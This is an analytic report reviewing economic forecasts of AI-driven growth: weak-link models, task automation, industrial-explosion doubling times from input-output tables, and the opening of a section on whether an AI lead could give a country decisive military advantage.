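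The effect on wages is much less certain. If machines were perfect substitutes for people, wages would stagnate unless new technology also made people more productive. If machines were close but imperfect substitutes, labor would be scarce relative to capital, and wages could rise quickly even as their share of income approached zero. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants whose skills differ from those of the existing workforce, and whose arrival hurts some workers but raises total wages.

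Wages could fall if investors moved their money from tools that people use into robots. They could also fall because a vast number of machine workers would compete with people for a fixed amount of land. If land earned 5% of income and technology improved only the machines, wages would rise unless the elasticity of substitution between people and machines was above about 20. That is extremely high, but the elasticity might exceed it if machines could do everything a person does. With perfect substitution, wages would eventually fall towards zero.

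Much therefore depends on whether people keep some work that machines can't quite match. Korinek suggests childcare, sport, religious services and the oversight of AI. Trammell and Korinek point out that people still spend money on horses and sailing boats long after engines replaced them, though this is better evidence of demand for old-fashioned services than of how much workers would earn by providing them.

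Rising wages early in automation would not guarantee high wages later. In one model that Trammell and Korinek review, wages rise while people concentrate on tasks that machines can't do, and then fall once few such tasks remain. By then nearly all new income would go to the owners of capital, and people who owned none would depend on taxes and transfers for any share of it.

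## Weak links: the argument that growth will change slowly

Even if full automation would greatly raise growth, an economy would first go through a period, perhaps a long one, in which machines do most of the work and people do the rest. In *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti argue that growth will pick up only slowly in this period, because the tasks people still do, which they call weak links, will limit what the whole economy can produce.

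The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger. It exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings turned brittle in the cold and leaked, and the quality of the other parts made no difference. The accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's O-ring model of economic development, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). In that model, a product keeps its full value only if every step goes right. A robot that gets each step right 96% of the time would complete a 20-step job without a mistake only 44% of the time.

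### What free software would be worth

Tasks have an elasticity of substitution, σ, just as thinking and computing power do in AI research. If a task becomes 1% cheaper relative to the others, firms use about σ% more of it relative to the others. The task's share of their spending therefore grows if σ is above 1 and shrinks if σ is below 1, in which case the tasks are complements.

Computing seems to complement other work. Jones and Tonetti note that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

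Now suppose AI could do some set of tasks in unlimited amounts, and that those tasks used to earn a share *s* of all income. If σ is below 1 and nothing else changes, total output is multiplied by

(1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1−σ))

The unlimited tasks no longer constrain output, so it depends only on the remaining tasks. With σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 − *s*).

| Share of income automated | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
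|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| One-third | +11% | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| Half | +19% | +35% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Most of the gain from automation comes when nearly all tasks are automated. Automating the tasks that account for half of all income doubles output, automating 95% raises it twentyfold, and automating 99% raises it a hundredfold.

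The answer also depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti used 0.3 in their March 2026 version, and the later figures are consistent with 0.2. Their evidence comes mostly from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, which tend to find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these values as upper bounds on σ, because firms can also respond to high wages by handing whole tasks to machines. The studies cover decades in which no machine could do most of what a worker does, but that may not matter much for σ, because a house needs both wiring and a roof whether people or machines install them.

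### Workers who change tasks

The table assumes that everyone stays at the same task. But if AI wrote all software for free, programmers would look for other work, and some would end up doing the tasks that hold the economy back.

If all the labour and equipment freed by automation moved to the remaining tasks and worked equally well there, output would be multiplied by (1 − *s*)^(−1/(1−σ)). With σ = 0.5, this is the square of the earlier figure, so automating the tasks that earn half of all income would multiply output by 4, and automating those that earn 95% would multiply it by 400. With σ = 0.3, automating half would multiply output by 2.7, compared with 1.35 if no labour or equipment moved.

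For many years, the real gain would probably fall between the case where no one moves to other work and the case where everyone does, because a programmer can't become an electrician in a month and a server can't be turned into a hospital bed. The gap between the two cases is large enough to make some widely quoted figures misleading. Conversable Economist reports a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. That matches the table's figure for σ = 0.2 when no one moves. If everyone could move, the same automation would raise GDP by about 140%. Jones and Tonetti's simulations let workers move, so they avoid this problem.

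### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti base their forecasts on a study of past growth. Total factor productivity in US private business grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Apart from the effects of education, people seem to have improved very little. They suggest that a graduate today would probably not be much better than a 1950 graduate at writing an essay without a computer.

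Growth therefore came mainly from moving tasks from people to machines. Automating a task brings almost no gain at first, because a firm switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. If machines had improved as fast but taken over no new tasks after 1950, productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower.

This result depends on knowing which tasks machines had taken over and when, and no official statistics record that. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By its estimates, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti called this method the key "weak link" in their results.

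If tasks moved to machines at half the estimated rate, the machines' minimum advantage would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the data would no longer show that automation drove growth. The main estimate has also changed. In January, it was that freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated essentially all productivity growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation. Different definitions explain some of the gap, but the 87% figure is best treated as provisional.

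### How long before growth changes

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run the model with two assumptions about how quickly machines improve and three about the last tasks that people do. The March version gives these results:

| The last human tasks | Machines improve as in private business since 1950 | All machines improve as fast as in the computer industry |
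|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually take over all of them | Growth explodes, but only after more than 75 years | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| People's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Growth rises very slowly towards 19% a year | Growth explodes |
| People always do 3% of tasks | Growth rises for decades, then falls towards 0.5% | Growth rises quickly, then falls towards 0.5% |

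If machines improve at the historical rate, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. If all machines improve as quickly as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Newer slides for a talk by Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, raise the 13% income gain to 15% and the nearly 10% growth rate to 13%. The faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so actual growth would first have to rise to that level.

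In the slower case, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether or not machines will eventually take over every task. All three paths look alike until people run out of tasks to hand over. Several decades of steady growth would therefore be weak evidence against an eventual explosion, and a modest rise in growth would be weak evidence for one.

Whether growth eventually explodes in the middle row depends on how strongly the feedback loop reinforces itself. With σ = 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's approximation for its strength is

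(0.5 + 1.43 × automation rate) ÷ 3

Here 0.5 is how fast people improve at their tasks, 3 is the economy's initial growth rate, and the automation rate is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, all in per cent. Growth explodes if the result is above 1. The estimated automation rate of 1.7% gives 0.98, and 1.75% would give 1. ChatGPT's answers can't be accurate to 0.05 percentage points, so we can't really tell from the model whether the result is above or below 1. This hardly matters for the next few decades, because growth changes very slowly when the result is close to 1 in either direction.

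### Slow gains and quick harms

Despite these numbers, Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, considers both rapid acceleration and "business as usual" possible over the next 25 to 30 years. If AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links, he writes, growth could exceed 5% a year. According to the biographical note in a Chinese translation, Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, he became a paid employee of Anthropic on 30 June 2026, after finishing the essay.

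Jones also argues that weak links may bring the risks forward while they delay the benefits. AI has to improve almost every task to make the economy much richer, but someone may need to disrupt only one to do great damage, for example by using an AI that is very good at programming to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, takes an example from Jones and Tonetti. If productivity rises tenfold at tasks worth 1% of GDP, output rises by less than 1%, but if it falls tenfold at the same tasks, output immediately drops by 68%.

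The 68% figure fits σ = 0.2 if the loss is measured immediately, before any workers move to the broken task. With σ = 0.5, the same failure would cut output by about 8%, and with σ = 0.2 but workers free to move, by about 6%. Neely's own examples are also milder. In November 2026 a faulty router at one radio facility in Arkansas stopped flights across the United States, and days later the failure of a system that calculates aircraft weight and balance delayed more than 1,000 Delta flights. Delta's crews switched to manual methods. The harm from a broken link therefore depends on whether anyone still knows another way to do the task, and Neely points out that people lose this skill as automation succeeds.

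### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects even less from AI in the near term. In 2024 he estimated that it would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or under 0.1 percentage points a year. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on those tasks (梁, 2026, *谁想体验一把集体失业？*). If AI affected 5% of tasks and cut their cost by 13%, for example, the gain would be 0.65%.

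Acemoglu's method is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of a known tool, but it takes the list of affected tasks and the saving on each as given. It leaves out improvements in AI that would add more tasks than he assumed, and new technologies that AI might help to invent. We can therefore learn very little from his estimate about transformative AI, which by definition would change far more than a small fraction of tasks.

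Acemoglu's estimate is also sensitive to its inputs. Jones and Tonetti mention a reply in which Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his figure.

### Adoption as the slow step

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the pace of change depends on adoption rather than invention. They call AI a "normal technology", a phrase Jones borrows for his business-as-usual scenario. A new model can appear in months, they say, but people then have to turn it into useful products, and organisations have to change how they work before the products make much difference. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm, as in medicine.

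Some history supports this view. Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. He also recalls that in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more, partly because reading scans is only one of their tasks.

Self-driving cars, another of Jones's examples, fit the argument less well. More than 20 years have passed since they raced across a desert in 2005, but for much of that time they didn't drive well enough, so that part of the delay came from developing the technology rather than adopting it. Future delays may also be shorter than past ones. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory to make good use of electric motors, whereas an office can start using a new AI model the day it comes out.

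In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are already exploding but call economic growth above 10% within 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely". They suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, which would still be at least double the historical US rate.

After 15 years of 10% growth, output would be about 3.1 times as high as after 15 years of 2% growth. The table uses the formulas for free tasks to show roughly how much of the economy's work would have to become free to make up the difference, ignoring any extra investment along the way.

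| | Nobody changes tasks | Everyone released moves |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.2 | 99% | 60% |
| σ = 0.5 | 68% | 43% |

Even the lowest figure would require machines to take over more than 40% of the economy's work, by value, within 15 years. That supports Moll and Imas's argument about timing, unless AI can spread far faster than earlier technologies did.

### Objections to the model

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects mainly to the structure of Jones and Tonetti's model. He was responding to an early version, in which output in 2040 was only 4% higher than without any acceleration.

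In the model, a new idea improves machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, and nobody can direct research at the tasks causing the delay. Coey points out that companies would have strong reasons to do that. Jones himself says that weak links are scarce and therefore earn high returns, which supports Coey's point. If electricians became the main limit on economic growth, anyone who built a robot electrician would make a fortune. But some tasks may remain hard to automate however much people spend on them.

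Coey also notes that the model treats all ideas as a single stock, so it can't represent AI research speeding itself up. The past 40 years of data also may not describe how research works once AI can help scientists combine earlier findings and choose better experiments.

Coey proposes counting AI systems as "digital workers", whose numbers grow with investment. This changes the model less than it might seem to, because its machines can already do any task once they are good enough, and investment already increases their number. The new category would matter mainly if digital workers were better than other machines at the last tasks left to humans, which is the point in dispute. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model with them.

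Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, thinks automation will happen faster than Jones assumes. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. He thinks nearly all of the disagreement is about when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. McCluskey expects that around 2030, and he reads Jones's slower scenario as putting it in the 2040s or later.

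Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. His main evidence is the rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete on METR's tests, and early results on robot dexterity. He also notes that some of Jones and Tonetti's data stop in 2017 and none go past 2023, which is too early to show the effect of recent models.

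McCluskey's point about the data is fair, but METR's tests mostly involve software, and there is much less evidence for his prediction that the trend carries over to physical work. He also says σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. That is true of labour, but he expects other limits, such as energy, to remain, and σ would still affect how much an energy shortage held back everything else.

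### Where the two camps differ

Growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines can do every task, as the forecasters of explosive growth also expect. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon machines will be able to do the last tasks, especially the physical ones.

In Jones and Tonetti's figures, people did 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, as in the past, the human share would fall to 5% in about 78 years. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, it would take about 31 years. For the share to fall to 1% by 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year from 2023. Machines have never taken over tasks at close to that rate, but no past machine could learn most jobs.

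The other disagreement is about how long employers, regulators and customers would take to adopt such machines once they existed. Even if McCluskey is right that a robot will outperform an electrician in 2030, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that people would still do most of the rewiring in 2045. Both disagreements matter more if σ is low, because a few remaining human tasks can hold back a much larger automated economy.

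### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests of whether information technology is about to make an economy grow much faster. If it is, capital's share of income should rise, information technology should become a larger part of all capital, and productivity growth should accelerate, among other signs.

Capital's share of income in US private business has risen since 2000. Jones and Tonetti put it at 35% in 1950, 33% in 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023. In their model, full automation would eventually drive the share towards 100%, while a share heading towards zero would mean that some human tasks were permanently holding the economy back. But at the pace since 2000, the share would take almost 150 years to reach 100%. The rise may also have causes other than automation. Jones and Tonetti assume perfect competition, so if companies gained the power to charge higher prices,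 the extra profit would be counted as income from capital.

Evidence from information technology suggests the opposite. Its share of business income fell while the total share going to capital rose, so its share of capital income dropped from about 13% around 2000 to about 7% recently.

US productivity growth has picked up, though only briefly so far. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson put it at about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4%, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. Brynjolfsson, who co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI, sees this as a sign that companies are starting to benefit from earlier investment in AI, but says it takes several quarters to confirm a trend. Spending on data centres could account for much of the GDP growth behind his figure, in which case it would reflect the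 cost of building AI more than the benefits of using it.

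## Industry that builds itself

Jones and Tonetti expect slow growth largely because people would still do physical work such as wiring buildings and looking after patients. But production could still grow very fast if machines took over only the physical work of making more machines. Robots could then build factories that make more robots, without the need for new human workers. The fast, compounding growth in physical production that would follow is called an industrial explosion.

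MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish an industrial explosion from a technology explosion, which is a burst of discovery. An industrial explosion needs no new science once AI and robots can replace physical labour. Countries could keep doubling their number of steel mills, power stations and lorries using existing designs.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, divide the process into three stages: people directed by AI, factories run entirely by robots, and production at molecular scale. They call the piece a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

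They expect an industrial explosion to start later than an intelligence explosion and to move more slowly at first. A company can run millions of copies of an AI model as soon as it has trained it, but would need years to build millions of robots. Researchers also have much more data on desk work than on physical work.

At first, AI would direct human workers. A builder might wear a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI system follow the job and advise on each step, while other systems planned the whole site. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold.

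| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | People leave desk jobs that AI has taken over |

The product is 12, which they round down. The threefold gain from better organisation looks too high, because some firms are more productive thanks to better equipment or a better location, which advice can't supply. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, uses a much smaller figure in his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. In his data, a US factory at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more from the same inputs than the average one, and AI could close only about a third of that gap. That would reduce the gain from better organisation to a factor of roughly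 1.2 and the total to about 5. Doubling the number of manual workers also wouldn't double output unless they had twice as much equipment.

In the next stage, robots do all the physical work, including making robots. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly the number of robots could double.

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method is to estimate how long factories take to produce their own value. US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of plant and equipment (misprinted as billions in the note), so reproducing the plant and equipment would take about two years. They assume that running day and night would more than cover the cost of robot labour, and that better control by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four, which brings their estimate to a year or less.

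The other method calculates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A US labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But robot makers would soon need new factories, and if robots doubled every year, a factory that normally pays for itself over ten years would have to do so in one. After allowing for this, and for savings on human engineers and managers, Davidson and Hadshar again estimate a doubling time of about a year. Their final estimate is more cautious, at "a few years, rather than months or decades". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

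Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. In related industries, costs have mostly halved after production doubled between one and five times. If the cost of robots halved with every three doublings of production, the first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, and so on. Physical limits would have to end the process, because otherwise even an unlimited number of doublings would fit within six years.

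Smaller machines can generally copy themselves faster, which is why Davidson and Hadshar expect production to move eventually to molecular scale, or nanotechnology. Since nobody has built such machines, they use animals as a guide. Fruit flies can double in number in days and rats in about six weeks, so they treat days or weeks as a plausible minimum doubling time for robots.

This is the weakest of their estimates, because a fly grows from food that other organisms have made and builds only more flies. Davidson and Hadshar also extrapolate falling robot costs until robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth. This gives doubling times ranging from a few days to less than a second, and we can't learn much from a method that allows an answer that short.

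### What an input-output table records

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, bases his estimate on much more detailed data from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, give the electricity, ore and machining used to make each dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

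The US government surveys businesses every five years, and its latest detailed table covers 402 industries in 2017. Other tables record the buildings and equipment each industry holds and how fast they wear out.

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Every industry then grows at the same rate, so the proportions between industries stay fixed.

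### An economy with two products

Suppose an economy has 100 machines and makes only steel and more machines. In a year, one machine can either make 20 tonnes of steel or build two new machines, using 10 tonnes of steel for each. Ten machines wear out every year.

| Machines making steel | Machines building machines | Steel made (tonnes) | New machines | Machines a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
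| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 40 | 130 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 100 | 190 |
| 20 | 80 | 400 | 40 | 130 |

Most of the steel goes unused in the top row, while the builders run out of it in the bottom row. An even split wastes nothing, and the economy can repeat it the next year with 95 machines on each job. At that split, the economy grows by 90% a year and doubles in about 13 months. If people took half of each year's extra machines for their own use, it would double in about 22 months.

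Nobody could find the right split among hundreds of industries by trial and error. Binder instead solves for the growth rate *g* that satisfies this equation for every product at once:

output = inputs used up + replacements for worn-out capital + *g* × capital in use

For machines in the even split, that is 100 = 0 + 10 + 0.9 × 100. All 1,000 tonnes of steel are used up as inputs.

### A doubling time of about a year

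Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 US production methods could double its physical output roughly every year. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more technical paper, models 398 US industries plus two new ones, robots and data centres, and tests several variants.

| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Factories keep their present hours | 1.2 years |
| Factories run round the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.9 years |
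| Round the clock, with robots and computing ten times as expensive | 1.5 years |
| Round the clock, with mining and energy needing twice the capital | 1.0 years |
| The same, with construction delays | 1.2 years |
| The same, with people consuming nearly half of what could be reinvested | 2.2 years |
| Round the clock, all electricity from nuclear power at 2030 costs | 1.4 years |
| Round the clock, all electricity from solar power and batteries at 2030 costs | 1.5 years |

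The construction delays average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Since builders use materials gradually, a six-month average delay corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

The essay overstates two of these results. It gives a doubling time of 20 months when half of output is reinvested, which fits the series only if construction takes no time. With construction delays, the doubling time would be about 28 months. The essay also says that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth, but in the series it cuts the growth rate by about 40%. Neither correction makes growth slow by ordinary standards.

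Binder's growth rates are much higher than the 28% a year that the one-sector formula gave for an economy with a capital-output ratio of 3 and full reinvestment. Much of today's capital is houses, offices and shops, which do little to produce more capital, and Binder's economy builds hardly any of them. Machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. The calculation doesn't depend on whether machines can replace doctors or babysitters, so many of the weak links that might limit GDP don't affect it.

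Binder measures physical output and doesn't convert it to GDP, because prices would change too much. So Moll and Imas could be right to doubt that GDP growth will exceed 10% within 15 years, even if steel and robot production doubled every year near the end of that period.

Binder repeated the calculation with less detailed data for 18 rich countries. Doubling times range from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures he considers unreliable. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on something peculiar to US industry. But Binder's estimates aren't fully independent of Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of about a year, since they credit him and a colleague with suggesting their preferred method.

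The US data on buildings and equipment are also less detailed than the list of 398 industries. They cover only about 70 broader groups, and Binder gives every industry the average for its group. A chip factory therefore counts as needing the same capital per dollar of output as other electronics factories, although it is unusually expensive.

Production methods would probably change too, and Binder thinks this could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Robots would not need offices, and firms might return to older methods that use more labour and less machinery, since labour would be cheap. Building a machine to last 30 years would make little sense if the economy doubled every year, because by the end of its life the machine would be a negligible part of the capital stock. Binder is much less sure of these shorter doubling times, some of which assume that a modern economy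 could mix methods from 1947, 1963 and later decades.

### Starting from today's economy

A country couldn't reach the maximum rate immediately because it would start with too many shops and too few machine-tool factories. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the fastest route to that rate from the present US economy without letting consumption fall. He measures progress by energy production because it is the slowest of the essential industries to expand.

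Energy output doubles in 4.3 years if factories keep their present hours, or in 2.4 years if they run round the clock. With construction delays and realistic saving, doubling takes about four to five years. If half of output is reinvested and construction delays average six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. If factories run round the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. Binder compares this with an Epoch AI estimate that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged.

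These results assume a central planner with perfect foresight. Real investors would make mistakes and might hesitate before moving money into robot factories. But companies will probably have built many more robots and data centres by the time AI can do all human work, which would shorten the transition.

In Binder's account, the boom would at first make physical goods more expensive because investors would compete for machinery and builders. Factories might hire more people for a while. This resembles Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, in which people move from desk jobs to manual work.

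### A robot that pays for itself in six weeks

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour that costs $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks by working 24 hours a day. It would have to work 1,000 hours, and six weeks contain 1,008.

But this calculation leaves out the cost of the computer that controls the robot. Binder's series assumes that matching a human brain takes a thirtieth of a $425,000 server, which adds about $14,000 and extends the payback time to nearly nine weeks. The estimate of the brain's computing power is uncertain by four orders of magnitude. If the true figure were 100 times higher, payback would take about five and a half years. Electricity is a minor cost, since a robot would use about one kilowatt.

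The calculation also assumes no repairs, no idle time and work as fast and accurate as a person's. A $100,000 robot that worked half the hours at half the speed would take about 18 months to pay for itself, even without counting the cost of the computer. That might still be a good investment, but an hour's work would earn less as robots became common.

Payback time differs from the time robots would need to double in number, because doubling also requires factories, metal and power. Binder's estimate of annual growth comes from the input-output tables and includes these inputs. Most errors in the six-week figure therefore affect the growth estimate only modestly, unless computing turns out to be far more expensive than he assumes.

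### Whether AI that can do remote work can run robots

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because remote work includes animation and mechanical engineering, which require an understanding of space and movement. He also thinks existing hardware is good enough. People have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through machines. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks that have no sense of touch.

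This is good evidence that a simple hand under intelligent control can do a lot, but it doesn't show that robots could match people's speed and cost. Binder notes that remote control has been worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. If the hardware were good enough for ordinary jobs, companies in rich countries could save money by having people in poorer countries operate robots over the internet. This is rare, which suggests that robot bodies or their connections to operators aren't good enough yet.

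Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* makes a related objection, that progress in robotics "isn't just an intelligence problem". It criticizes forecasts of rapid progress for not specifying which problems AI would have to solve. Binder gives some specifics, but treats limited dexterity as something advanced AI would easily fix.

The history of industrial robots supports some caution. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that a computer-controlled arm was stacking blocks at MIT by 1961, and factories have used such arms for sixty years. Yet Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* reports that the robots in wide use still do specific jobs, such as repeating one movement on a production line or moving pallets. Brooks says people see a humanoid and assume it can do everything a human can. Binder would reply that robots lacked an AI able to see and think, and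 recent progress gives his view some support.

Robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The Google DeepMind system on Mercedes-Benz lines is impressive for a robot, but it would fail on one part in 25, and someone else would have to handle those. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. By Davidson and Hadshar's count, manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids in total by May 2025. Most were companion robots or models such as SoftBank's Pepper, so far fewer could do useful factory work.

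An industrial explosion doesn't depend on humanoid robots, however. *Toward deep automation* expects AI to transform production but calls the idea of humanoids simply replacing people in factories cartoonish. Binder also expects tools mounted directly on robot arms, self-driving excavators and factories laid out for machines. Redesigning factories this way would avoid some of the hardest dexterity problems, but his calculation with 2017 methods doesn't include the time it would take.

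### Minerals, energy and chips

Binder's argument about minerals is fairly strong for the first few doublings. Iron and aluminium are abundant, and mining is only about 1% of output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Copper has the most constrained supply of the bulk metals. Mined ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and now averages about 0.5%, and Binder estimates that an economy ten times larger would have to use ore at about 0.15%. Below about 0.1%, extraction could take hundreds of times more energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, though the cables would be thicker.

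Oil would run short much sooner. Binder estimates that people have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, leaving 1.5 trillion barrels. Building a second capital stock as large as today's would use 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, and an economy five times today's size would need more oil than remains. Coal could last much longer, but using it would severely harm the climate. These estimates come from appendices that Binder says he wrote with heavy AI assistance and polished less than the main text.

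Solar power, batteries and nuclear plants could replace fossil fuels and still allow a doubling time of under two years. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader objected that the four hours of battery storage in the solar case would not give reliable power. Binder agreed and said that batteries can be expensive. The solar case's doubling time of 1.5 years is therefore probably too short.

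Even with ample minerals, output couldn't double every year for long. It would reach the limit on land in about six years and the limit on sunlight in about twelve, compared with 16 and 32 years at 30% annual growth. But a few years of doubling would be enough to transform the economy.

Chips may be a more immediate problem. Another reader argued that chip production is so complex and slow to expand that money might not speed it up enough. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital required, and that building more factories at once can offset a longer wait. He also admitted that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a broader industry in his data. That could well be true of chips, because he assigns chip factories the average capital needs of the electronics industry.

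### Whether law and slow adoption only cause delay

Binder accepts that regulation would slow an industrial explosion but doubts that it could prevent one. He argues that if one US state banned the robots, investors would build in another, and that if the United States held back, China might not. He expects that some government would allow the robots, because a country that did so would become far richer within a few years.

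That argument works only if a willing country can get what it needs. Robots would need advanced AI and chips, which few companies can make. Binder himself mentions that the US government temporarily restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. A few governments acting together could probably stop a small country from starting an industrial explosion, but would find it much harder to stop China or the United States.

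Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error" beside the uncertainty over whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. This is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion ever happens. But a few years could matter a great deal to governments preparing for one, and adoption could take decades, as it did with electricity. He expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like a new kind of machine. That seems plausible for office work, but a robot factory also needs land, permits and a connection to the power grid. His estimate of four to eight months assumes no regulatory delay.

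Machines might also remain unable to do some tasks. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone else could move to those tasks. This is an upper limit, since it assumes anyone could learn those tasks and do them equally well.

The objection about demand is the hardest to answer from the input-output tables. One reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a car every other day. The Foundation for American Innovation argued in 2023 that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. Binder notes that bringing everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is only three or four doublings, and people would need the income to pay for it.

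A forum user who shared Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, because the tables show how fast factories could reproduce, but whether anyone would keep reinvesting so much depends on people's motives. Binder points to competition as a motive. If two equal countries could each grow at his maximum rate, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the industry of the second after two years. Fear of falling behind could keep governments building factories long after consumers stopped wanting more goods.

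## Decisive military advantage: how a lead in AI might become dominance

Some writers think the leading country in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all others. The term comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a set of notes for an online reading group, summarises the idea as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination".

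That standard is much higher than ordinary military superiority. The United States has had the world's strongest armed forces for decades, but it could not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021. A country that alone has a powerful weapon can also fall short if it has too few of them or rivals soon build their own. Under Bostrom's definition, a country could have a decisive strategic advantage and choose not to use it.

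The case that AI could provide one rests on four premises:

1. A lead in AI would let a country invent weapons sooner, produce far more of them, or outdo its rivals in cyber attack and command. Any one of these routes might be enough.
2. The lead would last long enough for the country to turn it into working forces.
3. Rivals could not deter the leader, for instance with nuclear retaliation.
4. The leader would be willing to use its advantage.

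### The American nuclear monopoly

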